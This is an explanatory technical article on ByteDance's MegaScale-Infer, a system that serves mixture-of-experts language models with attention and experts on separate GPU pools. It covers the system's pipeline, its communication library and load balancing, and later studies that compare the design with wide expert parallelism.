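# MegaScale-Infer: how ByteDance serves mixture-of-experts models with attention and experts on separate GPUs

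## What MegaScale-Infer is and why sparse models leave GPUs idle

MegaScale-Infer is a system for running large language models on clusters of graphics processors (GPUs). Researchers at Peking University and ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, built it for mixture-of-experts (MoE) models, the design behind most of the largest language models today. The attention modules and experts in such a model normally share GPUs. MegaScale-Infer puts them on separate groups of GPUs to generate more text per GPU while answers still appear at an acceptable speed for users.

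Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) posted the first version of their *MegaScale-Infer* paper on arXiv on 3 April 2025 and the fourth on 26 July. They presented it, under a slightly changed title, at the networking conference SIGCOMM in Coimbra, Portugal, that September. They report that the system produces up to 1.90 times as much output per GPU as the best existing systems, and say that ByteDance already uses it in its own services. The name echoes MegaScale, a system for training models that ByteDance described in 2024.

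### How a model produces an answer

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It passes each token through a stack of layers, and each layer has two main parts. The attention module relates the current token to all the earlier ones. The feed-forward network (FFN) then transforms each token separately by multiplying it with large matrices of trained weights. After the last layer, the model produces one new token and adds it to the text. It repeats this until it produces a token that marks the end.

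In each layer of a dense model, every token goes through the same FFN, whereas an MoE layer has many FFNs, called experts, and each token uses only a few of them. A small gating network scores the experts for each token and sends the token to the k experts with the highest scores, which is called top-k routing. The layer then adds up their outputs, weighted by score. Mistral's Mixtral 8x22B has 56 layers with eight experts each and sends every token to two of the eight. It has about 141 billion parameters, of which each token uses only about 39 billion. Developers can therefore make a model much larger without a proportional increase in computation per token.

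A model answers a request in two phases. In prefill, it reads the whole prompt at once and produces the first token of the answer. In decoding, it produces the remaining tokens one at a time. Attention needs intermediate results, called keys and values, for every earlier token. The system stores them in GPU memory, in the KV cache, to avoid recomputing them at each step. The cache grows by one entry per layer with every token, and attention reads all of it at every decoding step.

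Decoding a single request makes poor use of a GPU, because the chip has to fetch billions of weights from memory to produce one token. Serving systems therefore process many requests in a batch. Batching works well for the FFN because all requests use the same weights, so the GPU can fetch a matrix once and apply it to every token in the batch. Attention gains almost nothing from batching, because each request has its own KV cache and twice as many requests mean twice as much cache to read.

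On their conference slides, Zhu and colleagues sort the cases by what holds the GPU back, its arithmetic or its memory:

| | Prefill | Decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | arithmetic | memory |
| FFN | arithmetic | memory in small batches, arithmetic in large ones |

The lower right cell is the relevant one for MegaScale-Infer. MoE models often don't reach its "large" side, although dense models usually do.

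### The batch size a GPU needs

To find how large the batch must be, let F be the number of arithmetic operations a GPU can do per second, and B the number of bytes it can fetch from memory per second. Multiplying a batch of b tokens, each represented by h numbers, by a weight matrix with h rows and n columns gives b × n results. Each result takes h multiplications and h additions, so the arithmetic takes 2bhn operations, or 2bhn/F seconds. The matrix holds hn numbers, each two bytes in the common bfloat16 format, so fetching it takes 2hn/B seconds.

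A GPU can fetch and compute at the same time, and the slower of the two sets the pace. The arithmetic units stay fully busy only if computing takes at least as long as fetching:

2bhn/F ≥ 2hn/B, which simplifies to b ≥ F/B.

The matrix dimensions cancel out, so the threshold depends only on the chip. Zhu and colleagues calculate a threshold of 156 tokens for Nvidia's A100, which does 312 trillion operations per second and fetches about 2 trillion bytes per second. For the H800, a later and faster chip, their specifications give about 288 tokens, because its arithmetic speed has improved more than its memory bandwidth.

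One of Mixtral's own matrices makes this concrete. It measures 6,144 by 16,384, or about 100 million numbers. An A100 needs roughly 100 microseconds to fetch it and about 0.65 microseconds to multiply one token by it. With a single request the arithmetic units would stand idle more than 99% of the time, and at 156 tokens the two times match. (The derivation leaves out the memory traffic for the tokens themselves, but at this batch size that adds only about 3.5%.)

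### What sparsity does to the batch

In a dense model, a batch of 156 requests brings 156 tokens to the FFN at each decoding step. In Mixtral the gating network spreads them out. Each token goes to two of eight experts, so each expert receives on average 156 × 2/8 = 39 tokens. The GPU still has to fetch every expert's weights in full, and then has only a quarter of the arithmetic needed to keep it busy. The expert layers can reach at most 25% of the chip's peak speed. With E experts, of which each token uses K, the general formula is

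utilization = min((K/E) × (B/F) × b, 1).

This theoretical ceiling assumes that tokens spread evenly over the experts, but Zhu and colleagues mention severe load imbalance in ByteDance's deployment. A layer cannot finish before its busiest expert does, so when the experts are on different GPUs, uneven routing pushes real utilization further below the ceiling.

Models have become far sparser since Mixtral. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Kimi (2026), also known as Moonshot, has 896 experts and routes each token to 16 of them. Its model card lists 2.8 trillion total parameters, of which each token uses 104 billion. Kimi describes K3.1 Pro, released in October 2026, as a post-trained version of K3, so the same ratio should hold for it. By the A100 arithmetic, a batch of 156 tokens would give each expert fewer than three tokens on average and limit GPU utilization to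 1.8%. Filling the experts would take 8,736 tokens per step, compared with 624 for Mixtral.

### Why not simply use a larger batch?

One obstacle is memory, because every request in the batch needs room for its KV cache on GPUs that also hold the model's weights. In *Infinite-LLM*, Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2024) measured this limit using LLaMA2-7B, a small dense model, on one A100. With contexts of 20 tokens, 1,800 requests fitted into memory, more than twice as many as the GPU could use effectively. With contexts of 20,000 tokens, only three fitted, and utilization of the GPU's arithmetic units fell to one percent of its short-context level.

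How tightly memory limits an MoE model's batch size depends heavily on the workload. Mixtral's weights take up about 282 of the 640 gigabytes on a server with eight A100s, which leaves around 358 gigabytes for KV caches. At Mixtral's dimensions, each token of context takes about 0.23 megabytes, so the server has room for some 1,500 requests of 1,000 tokens, but fewer than 50 requests of 32,000 tokens. With short requests, memory alone would not keep Mixtral from a batch of 624, but with long documents the batch would fall far short of that. A model like Kimi K3 needs a batch fourteen times as large.

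Newer attention designs have loosened this limit considerably. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a series of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes a scheme that merges the cache entries of several neighboring tokens into one. Some layers merge a few tokens at a time and others many more, and most cached numbers take one byte instead of two. With a context of a million tokens, the cache shrinks to about 2% of what a common attention design would need, so the same memory could hold roughly fifty times as many requests of that length. The memory calculation behind the 2025 argument therefore needs to be redone for a 2026 model.

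Even with spare memory, latency limits the batch size. Attention reads every request's cache at every step, so each added request makes the step longer, and no user in the batch sees the next token until the step finishes. Zhu and colleagues set the limit at 150 milliseconds between tokens.

An operator could also spread the model over more GPUs. Under expert parallelism (EP), each GPU holds only some of the experts and receives tokens for them from all the other GPUs. This also pools tokens, without separating attention from the experts. Zhu and colleagues point out that it adds communication, but how much this slows serving depends on the engineering. *DeepSeek-V4* reports that communication within one of the model's MoE layers takes less time than computation, and describes software that runs the two at the same time, so that most of the transfer adds no delay. The case for MegaScale-Infer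 therefore depends not only on pooling but also on whether there is a benefit to scaling attention and experts separately.

### Several copies of attention, one set of experts

MegaScale-Infer copies the attention modules onto several groups of GPUs and keeps a single set of experts. Each attention replica handles its own requests and stores their KV caches. At every layer, all the replicas send their tokens to the same experts, which process them together and return the results.

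For Mixtral, four replicas with 156 requests each supply 624 tokens, which brings every expert back to 624 × 2/8 = 156 tokens. The expert GPUs fetch their weights as often as before but do four times as much work with them. If each replica handles 156 requests, the number of replicas needed is E/K. By that rule Kimi K3 would need 56 replicas, so a very sparse model calls for a large installation.

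The attention GPUs, meanwhile, no longer store any experts, which make up most of an MoE model's weights, so nearly all of their memory is free for KV caches. Their arithmetic units remain underused, though, because the speed of attention during decoding is limited by memory reads, however the GPUs are arranged. Zhu and colleagues call their arrangement "disaggregated expert parallelism". The more general name for running attention and experts on separate GPUs is attention-FFN disaggregation (AFD).

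### Two similar ideas

AFD is different from the separation of prefill and decoding, which many serving systems use, including MegaScale-Infer. In that separation, one cluster reads the prompt and passes the KV cache to another cluster, which writes the answer, so that long prompts do not delay answers already in progress. This transfer happens once per request. AFD splits every layer of the model, so a token has to travel from attention to the experts and back in each one. In Mixtral, which has 56 layers, that makes 112 transfers for every token of the answer.

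MegaScale-Infer applies AFD inside the decoding cluster, where the experts receive too few tokens to keep their GPUs busy. This is rarely a problem in prefill, because the model processes all of a prompt's tokens together. A single 624-token prompt gives each Mixtral expert an average of 156 tokens.

Lin and colleagues, most of them at the Chinese company Alibaba, had separated attention from the rest of the model before ByteDance, in January 2024, but their aim was to handle very long requests. The KV cache of such a request can fill one GPU's memory and crowd out other requests while GPUs elsewhere in the cluster have memory to spare. Their system, Infinite-LLM, splits the cache into blocks and stores some of them on other machines. Moving the blocks back at every step would be slow, so the system sends the current token's query to them instead. Each machine computes attention over its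 own blocks and returns a partial result and two numbers, which let the system combine the partial results into exactly what ordinary attention would give. For a context of 131,072 tokens, sending the query took 0.36 milliseconds, compared with 7.48 milliseconds for sending the cache. On 32 A100s, Infinite-LLM produced 1.35 to 3.4 times as much output as the systems it was compared with.

Zhu and colleagues credit Infinite-LLM with the basic idea, but argue that it suits MoE models less well. Infinite-LLM was designed for dense models, where memory capacity is the bottleneck and every token goes to the same FFN. In an MoE model, the bottleneck is sparsity, and the tokens' destinations change at every layer, which makes the network traffic much harder to organize. The argument is plausible, but their experiments don't test it, because they compare MegaScale-Infer with vLLM and TensorRT-LLM,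 two widely used serving programs that keep attention and experts together.

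## Dividing the model, sizing the two GPU pools and connecting them

Once attention and the experts run on separate GPUs, each pool can sit idle while the other computes, and both can sit idle while tokens cross the network. Most of MegaScale-Infer's design deals with these two problems.

### What each node holds

A deployment consists of attention nodes and expert nodes, each with one to eight GPUs inside a single server. Each attention node holds one attention replica with its KV caches. It also runs the gating network, which must choose each token's experts before the token is sent to them. Each expert node holds one expert, so Mixtral needs eight expert nodes regardless of the number of attention nodes.

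The GPUs within a node share the work by tensor parallelism. If an expert node has two GPUs, each stores half of Mixtral's 6,144 by 16,384 matrix and multiplies by that half, then the two combine their results. This takes a lot of communication, so it stays within a server, where the connection between GPUs can be much faster than the network between servers. MegaScale-Infer also runs this communication at the same time as the neighboring matrix multiplication.

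One expert per node would be impractical for a very sparse model such as Kimi K3, which would need 896 expert nodes. But this doesn't seem to be a strict rule, since Zhu and colleagues' load-balancing method can place several experts on a node.

### The ping-pong pipeline

In an invented example, a model has 56 layers, attention and the experts each need 0.4 milliseconds per layer, and a transfer takes 0.15 milliseconds each way. If all the requests move as one unit, a layer takes 0.4 + 0.15 + 0.4 + 0.15 = 1.1 milliseconds, and each pool is busy for only 36% of that time.

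MegaScale-Infer instead splits the batch into m micro-batches and passes them back and forth. While the experts process the first, attention works on the second, and others are in transit. Let T_a and T_e be the times that attention and the experts need for one micro-batch in one layer, T_f the longer of the two, and T_c the time for a transfer in one direction. Zhu and colleagues give three conditions for keeping both pools busy:

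- T_a ≈ T_e
- T_c < T_f
- m × T_f ≥ 2 × (T_f + T_c)

If the first condition fails, the faster pool waits for the slower one in every layer. If the second fails, the network becomes the slowest stage, and adding micro-batches only lengthens the queue. The third condition sets the number of micro-batches. Its right side is the time one micro-batch needs to pass through attention, travel to the experts, pass through them and return. Its left side is the work a pool has in the meantime, which must last until the first micro-batch is back.

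For a model with L layers, the time to produce one token for every request in the batch is

T_total = T_a + T_e + 2T_c + T_f(mL − 1).

The first three terms cover the first micro-batch's pass through the first layer. After that, the pipeline completes one micro-batch's pass through one layer every T_f, and mL − 1 such passes remain.

In the example, m must be at least 2 × (1 + 0.15/0.4) = 2.75, so the pipeline needs three micro-batches, and the total is 1.1 + 0.4 × 167 = 67.9 milliseconds. If a slower network raised T_c to 0.25 milliseconds, the minimum would rise to 3.25, and three micro-batches would leave each pool idle about 8% of the time. Four would keep both pools busy, and the total would be 1.3 + 0.4 × 223 = 90.5 milliseconds.

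The slower network doesn't reduce throughput here, but users wait longer for each token. Four micro-batches contain a third more requests than three of the same size, and the step takes a third longer, so the system produces the same number of tokens per second. Both times per token are well within the 150-millisecond limit, but more layers or slower GPUs would bring them closer to it.

### Searching for a deployment plan

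An operator still has to choose the number of GPUs per node, the number of attention nodes, the number of micro-batches and the batch size. MegaScale-Infer searches for the combination with the highest throughput per unit cost:

1. It goes through the possible numbers of GPUs per attention node and per expert node, typically 1, 2, 4 or 8, and discards combinations that lack the memory for the weights.
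2. For each remaining pair, it calculates how many attention nodes make T_a and T_e roughly equal.
3. It tries three and four micro-batches. Zhu and colleagues stop at four because smaller pieces make the experts' matrix multiplications less efficient.
4. It uses a performance model to find the largest batch that meets the latency limit, calculates throughput per unit cost and keeps the best plan.

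That makes at most 4 × 4 × 2 = 32 plans for a given pair of GPU types, few enough to check them all.

For the second step, Zhu and colleagues treat computing time as a straight line. With b_a tokens per micro-batch on each attention node and b_e on each expert node, T_a = k₁b_a + k₂ and T_e = k₃b_e + k₄. They obtain the four constants by measuring real hardware. If n_a is the number of attention nodes, each expert receives b_e = b_a × n_a × K/E tokens. Setting the two times equal and ignoring the fixed parts k₂ and k₄ gives

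n_a = (k₁/k₃) × (E/K).

The simpler rule of E/K replicas from the previous section is the special case in which an additional token adds the same time to attention as to an expert. The constant k₁ grows with context length, as the KV cache does. A service for long documents therefore needs more attention nodes than a chat service running the same model, and a plan fits only the request lengths the operator expected.

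Memory sets another limit. With s tokens of context per request on average, each attention node must satisfy

4 × m × b_a × s × h × L/g + 2P_a < tp_a × C_a.

The first term is the size of the KV caches for all m micro-batches, with keys and values stored at two bytes per number. As before, h numbers represent each token, and g query heads share each set of keys and values. The second term is the size of the attention weights, with P_a parameters at two bytes each. The right side is the node's total memory, from tp_a GPUs with C_a bytes each.

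A Mixtral attention node with two 80-gigabyte A100s might handle three micro-batches of 128 requests each. The key-value cache takes about 0.23 megabytes per token, so with contexts of 1,000 tokens the caches fill 88 gigabytes. The attention weights add about 10, and the total fits in the node's 160 gigabytes. With contexts of 2,000 tokens, the caches alone would need 176 gigabytes, so the node would have to take fewer requests.

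### How a wrong plan reveals itself

Zhu and colleagues tested the balance on DBRX, a model with 132 billion parameters and 16 experts, four of which process each token. They kept the number of micro-batches at three and varied the number of attention replicas from 1 to 16.

From one to four attention replicas, throughput per GPU rose while the time per token stayed the same, because attention was the bottleneck and the experts had spare capacity to process the additional tokens. At eight replicas, the computing times for attention and experts were about equal, and throughput per GPU peaked without a noticeable increase in latency. At 12 and 16, latency rose and throughput per GPU fell because the experts had become the bottleneck, leaving attention nodes idle for part of the time.

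An operator can use the same signs to judge the number of attention replicas. There were too few if adding one raises output without changing latency, and there are now too many if it mainly makes users wait longer.

The result also shows why the search needs measurements. The simple E/K rule would give DBRX four replicas, but eight performed best in the test. By the balancing formula, each additional token adds about twice as much time on an attention node as on an expert node. The optimum could be somewhat above or below eight, because the nearest values tested were four and twelve.

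### Why ByteDance wrote its own communication library

At every layer, M attention GPUs have to send tokens to N expert GPUs, and the destinations aren't known until the gating network has run. Zhu and colleagues first compared NCCL, Nvidia's general library for communication between GPUs, with perftest, a simple CPU-controlled network benchmark. In each test, one sender transmitted 128 kilobytes to each of 8, 16 or 32 receivers. NCCL's median delay was far higher. The gap was wider among the slowest 1% of transfers, especially with 32 receivers.

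These rare delays matter because Mixtral requires 112 transfers per token. A delay that affects one transfer in a hundred would occur about once per token, and the other nodes would have to wait.

Zhu and colleagues trace the higher median delay to three features of NCCL. It copies data to an intermediate buffer before sending. It processes at most eight send operations at a time, so sending to 32 receivers takes four rounds. It also performs general setup and checks for every group of transfers. Their explanation for the rare long delays is less certain because it relies on earlier studies that attribute such delays to GPU synchronization and memory access, both common in NCCL, and their own test doesn't isolate these causes.

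In ByteDance's replacement, the M2N library, the CPU controls the transfer while the data moves directly between GPU memory and the network card. The sender works as follows:

1. The CPU waits until the GPU has finished the previous computation and filled the send buffer. The library has registered this buffer with the network card in advance.
2. The CPU blocks the GPU's task queue, so that the next task cannot overwrite the buffer.
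3. It instructs the network card to write the data straight into the remote buffer, a technique called remote direct memory access (RDMA). A short notice travels with the data.
4. It checks the card's completion queue until the card confirms delivery.
5. It changes a flag in shared memory, which releases the task queue.

The receiver's CPU likewise waits until its buffer is free and blocks the task queue. It then checks for arrival notices, performs a flush so that the GPU reads the new data, and releases the queue. In ByteDance's measurements, this method had several times the throughput of NCCL at typical message sizes.

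Tests at larger scale exposed two more problems. First, data flows in both directions at once in a ping-pong pipeline, and the small acknowledgement packets that confirm delivery got stuck behind data packets. Senders then waited for confirmation of data that had already arrived, so ByteDance gave acknowledgements their own high-priority queue. Second, the network's congestion control, which slows senders down to prevent overload, added long delays when some receivers had to receive much more data than others. ByteDance tuned it to restrict senders less and settle faster.

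NCCL has changed since the 2025 comparison, so those results don't show how far behind a current version would be. *GPU-Initiated Networking for NCCL* (2025) describes functions that let programs on the GPU start network transfers themselves, and *NCCL EP* (2026) presents an interface for sending tokens to experts and collecting the results.

### Should the CPU or the GPU run the network?

In *DeepEP*, DeepSeek's communication library, the GPU instead gives the network card its instructions. Zhu and colleagues object that this uses the GPU's computing units, streaming multiprocessors (SMs), at both ends of the transfer. An H800 has 132 SMs, and *HOCCL* (2026) reports that expert-parallel communication occupied up to 32 of them in a training test. The first version of *DeepEP* uses 24 in its example for training and prefill.

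The objection is weaker for decoding, which is where MegaScale-Infer splits attention from the experts. The first version of DeepEP, DeepSeek's library, had a decoding mode that transferred data in the background without occupying any SMs. V2 no longer supports that mode, but it cuts the number of SMs used in DeepSeek-V3-style training from 24 to between four and six, or 3–5% of the SMs on an H800.

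In ByteDance's approach, an attention GPU still has to sort tokens by destination and pack them together before the CPU can send them. MegaScale-Infer reduces this overhead by merging the packing with the gating computation.

Speed depends on the size of the messages. A CPU has a higher clock speed and can start a single transfer sooner, while a GPU can manage many connections in parallel and start more transfers per second. Zhu and colleagues therefore expect CPUs to do well with large messages and GPUs with very small ones. Their own messages are large. With micro-batches of 128 tokens and two GPUs per attention node, each attention GPU in a Mixtral deployment sends each expert GPU on average

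128 × 2/8 × 6,144 × 2/2 = 196,608 bytes.

The message size comes from 32 tokens of 6,144 numbers at two bytes each, divided between two GPUs. At full speed, a 200-gigabit network card sends a message of this size in about eight microseconds. Zhu and colleagues say a single CPU thread can keep the connection full with such messages.

Sparser models produce smaller messages. If Kimi K3 represented tokens with as many numbers as Mixtral, the same calculation would give about 14 kilobytes per expert, although several experts on one GPU could share a message. Sending tokens singly makes the messages smaller still. Mao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *UCCL-EP*, put a token in DeepSeek-V3 at about 7 kilobytes, so each GPU on a 400-gigabit network handles up to seven million operations per second. *fabric-lib* (2025) explains that DeepSeek's method, which sends tokens singly, begins its first transfer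 sooner but puts more packets on the network, while a CPU-controlled bulk transfer starts later and uses the network more efficiently.

Later work suggests that Zhu and colleagues overestimated the advantage of letting GPUs start transfers of small messages. Mao and colleagues let the GPU write short commands into a queue, from which several CPU threads start the transfers, and report performance comparable to DeepSeek's original library on Nvidia hardware. Yan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *A Fast, Programmable GPU-to-CPU Invocation Layer for GPU-Initiated Communication*, argue that a GPU thread is slow at operating a network card because the work is a series of small dependent steps. Their CPU-based system, built at AMD, cut the delay of expert communication by a factor of up to 2.3 relative to the best existing software on AMD GPUs, and the time per output token by up to 29%. The choice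 between using the CPU and the GPU to start transfers now seems to depend at least as much on how efficiently the GPU can hand work to the CPU as on message size.

DeepSeek turns congestion control off. It first did so because it saw little congestion in production, and in V2 because congestion control reduces maximum bandwidth. ByteDance found delays under uneven traffic, so it kept congestion control on but tuned it.

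### Popular experts and long requests

The pipeline conditions assume that all nodes in a pool finish at about the same time, but the uneven routing in ByteDance's production traffic would often prevent this. MegaScale-Infer therefore makes extra copies of popular experts and divides their tokens among the copies. A greedy algorithm uses traffic from a previous period to search for the placement that minimizes the load on the busiest node. It assigns even an unpopular expert a minimum load, so that a node full of rarely used experts isn't treated as idle.

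Zhu and colleagues found that each expert's share of the tokens stayed fairly stable from batch to batch during decoding but fluctuated much more during prefill. They therefore keep expert placement fixed or update it periodically for decoding, and adjust it more often for prefill. However, the published evidence for this stability is limited to four batches from a short time window, in one layer. It doesn't show how the load changes over a day or when users switch to different tasks.

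Load can also be uneven across attention nodes. Two nodes with 100 requests each can take very different amounts of time if one has contexts of 500 tokens and the other has contexts of 5,000, because the second has ten times as much cache to read. ByteDance measures how long the main operations take at various context lengths and batch sizes, then composes each node's batch to match a target time.

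In *AFORE*, Li, Jiang and colleagues (2026) compared even and uneven artificial routing to measure the effect of an overloaded expert. Uneven routing reduced throughput by 11.9% when attention and experts shared GPUs, and by 20.1% when they were separate. With separate GPUs, the attention pool also has to wait for the busiest expert GPU.

AFD also offers a way to reduce this loss, because the attention side determines which experts a micro-batch will need before the tokens reach them. AFORE, the system that Li and colleagues built, sends the token counts for each expert ahead to a scheduler, which decides whether additional copies of busy experts would save more time than they take to make. The expert GPUs then copy the weights among themselves while they are still computing earlier micro-batches. Copying took about half a millisecond on average, and about two milliseconds were available.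 In all 324 cases that Li and colleagues sampled, the copies were ready in time.

In one test, the busiest expert GPU had 1.70 times the average load with a fixed placement. Moving experts according to the previous step's traffic reduced this to 1.42, and using the counts for the coming micro-batch reduced it to 1.10. Across four workloads, AFORE raised throughput by 29.8% on average over a fixed placement. That placement had no extra copies of popular experts, so it was a weaker baseline than ByteDance's method. In a fairer comparison, AFORE's throughput was 10.1–17.6% higher than that of the best alternative on each workload. The alternatives included DeepSeek's load balancer, which periodically updates placement from past traffic, much as ByteDance does.

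These results are evidence against ByteDance's view that occasional updates are enough for decoding, but Li and colleagues deliberately used workloads whose demand for experts shifts over time. ByteDance would gain less if its traffic is as stable as its sample suggests. The experiments also used only eight expert GPUs and copied weights over the fast links inside a server. A model like Kimi K3 would probably need experts on many servers, and copying weights between them would take longer.

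## Checking the gains: ByteDance's measurements and later tests

MegaScale-Infer's largest published gains come from decoding tests against colocated serving, in which attention and experts run on the same GPUs. Later studies compared attention-FFN disaggregation (AFD) with better-tuned colocated systems, and most of the advantage disappeared on identical GPUs.

### ByteDance's test on 64 identical GPUs

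Zhu and colleagues used eight servers, each with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs from Nvidia's Ampere generation, which includes the A100. Each GPU had its own 200-gigabit network card. They tested DBRX, Mixtral 8x22B and Scaled-MoE, a 317-billion-parameter model with a similar structure but more experts. The requests came from ByteDance's own services, with a median of 571 tokens in the prompt and 159 in the answer. The time between tokens had to stay within 150 milliseconds.

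During decoding on Mixtral and DBRX, MegaScale-Infer produced up to 2.56 times as many tokens per GPU as vLLM and up to 1.28 times as many as TensorRT-LLM. On Scaled-MoE, the ratios were 7.11 and 1.90. The average time between tokens was similar for all three systems, so the gain didn't come from making users wait longer.

Of the two baselines, TensorRT-LLM was about twice as fast as vLLM on the smaller models, although both run attention and experts on the same GPUs. Better-optimized code therefore mattered more for these models than moving the experts to other GPUs.

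### What the ratios leave out

These ratios cover decoding only. With prefill included, the gain on identical GPUs was at most 1.18 times, because separation doesn't speed up that phase. If the 1.18 belongs to the same comparison as the 1.90, decoding took only about 32% of the baseline's GPU time:

1/(0.68 + 0.32/1.90) = 1.18.

The benefit thus depends heavily on answer length. If decoding took 80% of the time, the same 1.90× decoding speedup would raise total throughput by a factor of 1/(0.20 + 0.80/1.90) = 1.61.

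The result for the largest model, Scaled-MoE, has a further weakness because vLLM and TensorRT-LLM needed two servers to run it, whereas each could serve Mixtral and DBRX on one. Zhu and colleagues attribute part of the baselines' poor result to slow communication between servers and to "certain implementation limitations" when the programs run on several machines. Their description of the baselines omits both programs' version numbers, which makes the comparison hard to repeat.

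### Which part of the design produced the gain?

Zhu and colleagues also measured the parts of the design separately. They started from vLLM, whose attention and matrix routines run about as fast as their own. Moving attention and experts to separate GPUs, with NCCL for communication, raised throughput by a factor of up to 4.66. Replacing NCCL with the M2N library raised it further, by a factor of up to 1.53.

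The product of the two factors is 7.13, almost the same as the 7.11 on Scaled-MoE, so both maxima probably come from that model. The 4.66 would then include both the benefit of separation and the effect of vLLM's difficulties with two servers. Separation must have contributed much less on the smaller models, because the complete system reached at most 2.56 there.

Another test varied the number of micro-batches in the ping-pong pipeline while keeping the size of each constant. Going from one micro-batch to two raised throughput by a factor of 1.9, close to the doubling that perfect alternation would give. Adding a third, which covers the transfer time, raised throughput by a further 10% for Mixtral, 28% for DBRX and 38% for Scaled-MoE, which runs on more GPUs and so needs more communication. A fourth micro-batch added little. The pipeline is clearly essential once attention and experts are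 on separate GPUs, but much of the idle time it removes was created by separating them.

To test the network alone, ByteDance had eight GPUs send 256 kilobytes each to eight others. The M2N library achieved 4.2 times NCCL's throughput. Its median delay was 68.2% lower, and its 99th-percentile delay was 92.9% lower. Throughput was 3.3 to 5.8 times NCCL's with four to 32 GPUs on each side. The whole system gained far less from the library because the pipeline can transfer data while the GPUs are computing.

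### A network limit on separation

ByteDance's baselines pooled tokens from at most 16 GPUs, while MegaScale-Infer pooled them from several servers. Expert parallelism can do the same without AFD by spreading the experts over many servers or a whole rack, an arrangement called wide EP. Each GPU then stores few experts, which leaves more room for KV caches. ByteDance's published tests don't include wide EP.

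Liu, Li and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu compared the two designs by calculation in *Revealing the Challenges of Attention-FFN Disaggregation for Modern MoE Models* (2026). They considered clusters of H800 servers, where each GPU can receive about 50 gigabytes per second from other servers and 160 from GPUs in its own server. The latency target gives each micro-batch a fixed time per stage, which limits how many tokens the network can deliver to an expert GPU.

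DeepSeek-V3, their main example, sends each token to eight of 256 experts. With few expert servers, a token usually needs several experts in the same server, so it can cross the network once and then travel over the faster internal links. This happens less often as the number of servers grows, and from eight servers on, the network alone determines how many tokens each GPU gets. Adding more servers still leaves fewer experts on each GPU, so each expert gets more tokens and its matrix multiplications run more efficiently. But the GPU's total work doesn't increase, so it finishes sooner and then sits idle.

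Liu and colleagues call this a "dead zone". They calculate that AFD on H800 clusters can use at most 33.1% of the expert GPUs' peak speed, even with perfectly efficient matrix multiplication. They estimate about 60% for expert computation under wide EP, but they base that figure on matrix multiplication tests combined with published data on batch sizes, so the comparison still needed a test on complete systems.

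They also expect AFD to handle uneven load less well than wide EP. Under wide EP, an operator can change the batch size one request at a time, but under AFD the ratio of attention to expert servers changes only by whole servers. If eight attention servers supply two expert servers, and uneven routing means the experts can handle 20% fewer tokens, the ideal number of attention servers falls to 6.4, so the operator has to choose six or seven.

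By this analysis, AFD works best on racks with fast links between all GPUs, and for models with large experts and low sparsity. Mixtral is such a model. Its experts do eight times as much arithmetic for every number they receive as those in DeepSeek-V3. ByteDance therefore tested AFD on a model that puts unusually little load on the network for the arithmetic it does. Newer models mostly have smaller experts and higher sparsity. This is a problem for AFD because the sparsity that leaves expert GPUs short of work also makes it harder for the network to keep them supplied.

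### Counting the GPUs that hold no requests

Expert GPUs in an AFD deployment store no KV caches, so they serve no requests of their own. In *AFD-Ledger*, Qiu, Qian and colleagues (2026) from Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Meituan ask whether the remaining GPUs can make up for this loss. They wrote a program that searches separately for the best AFD deployment and the best colocated one under the same budget and latency limit.

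In one calculation with 72 H200 GPUs, AFD raised the utilization of the arithmetic units during expert computation from 27.9% to 84.3%, but the deployment produced 71% as much output as the best colocated one. MegaScale-Infer's original argument was about this utilization, and the example shows that raising it is not enough to outperform colocation.

*AFD-Ledger*, published in August 2026, reports that AFD led in only seven of 36 settings with identical GPUs. All seven used Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, and AFD led in none of the 18 settings for DeepSeek-V3.2. In AFD's strongest case, on A100s, 145 GPUs held requests, compared with 192 in the colocated deployment. But each could hold 64 requests instead of 32, and the time per token hardly changed, so output was 1.51 times as high.

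The count of seven depends on the study's latency limits, which ranged from 6 to 20 milliseconds per token, while ByteDance allowed 150 milliseconds. AFD's strongest result came at the loosest of the study's limits, so AFD might be the better choice more often when slower answers are acceptable.

Qiu and colleagues checked their program against real deployments of Meituan's LongCat 2.0 on 160 Huawei Ascend 910C cards, with contexts from 32,000 to 120,000 tokens. As the program had predicted, colocated serving was faster for the shorter contexts and AFD was faster for the longer ones. The predicted throughput ratios were off by 6.6–9.6%, in AFD's favor.

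### FastAFD: a measured comparison with wide EP

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *FastAFD* that the evidence against AFD on modern Nvidia racks had come from calculations. Besides the Baidu and Meituan studies, they cite *How Far Can Disaggregation Go?* (2026), in which Wu and colleagues explored possible designs for a cluster of 128 B200 GPUs and found that serving without separation still had the highest throughput. The measurements in AFD's favor were made on older hardware and against weaker baselines.

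In November 2026, Fu and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, reported tests of both designs on Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 GPUs in 18 nodes. Its links are fast enough that sending a token to another node takes no longer than sending it within one. They built an AFD system, FastAFD, and compared it with vLLM. Both systems used the same attention routines and the same number format for the experts. For vLLM, they spread the experts over 4, 8, 16, 32 or 64 GPUs. For FastAFD, they used one expert node and varied the number of attention nodes. They compared the best setting of each system for each workload, counted every GPU and left out prefill.

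Compared with vLLM on a single four-GPU node, FastAFD produced 1.30 to 2.36 times as much output per GPU. Widening vLLM's expert parallelism removed most of that lead. The table gives FastAFD's throughput relative to the best wide EP setting:

| Model | Total / active parameters (billions) | 4K context | 8K context | 16K context |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 229 / 10 | 1.00 | 1.02 | 1.02 |
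| Qwen3-235B | 235 / 22 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 397 / 17 | 1.16 | 1.10 | 0.99 |

The measurements also differed from one of the calculations. Qiu and colleagues had analyzed an earlier FastAFD result for Qwen3 at 8K and predicted that AFD would achieve 0.99 times the performance of wide EP across all 72 GPUs. On the real rack, wide EP was fastest for this workload with 16 GPUs and slowed at greater widths, and AFD outperformed it by 10%.

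### Why the gain varies

Fu and colleagues split the speedup into three factors:

speedup = (b_A/b_V) × (T_V/T_A) × r/(r + 1).

The batch gain, b_A/b_V, is the number of requests on each FastAFD attention GPU divided by the number on each vLLM GPU. It exceeds 1 because attention GPUs store no experts. The overlap gain, T_V/T_A, is the time vLLM takes for a decoding step divided by the time FastAFD takes. A vLLM GPU runs attention and its experts one after the other, while FastAFD runs them at the same time on different GPUs. The last factor lowers the total gain because, with r attention nodes for each expert node, only r out of every r + 1 nodes serve requests.

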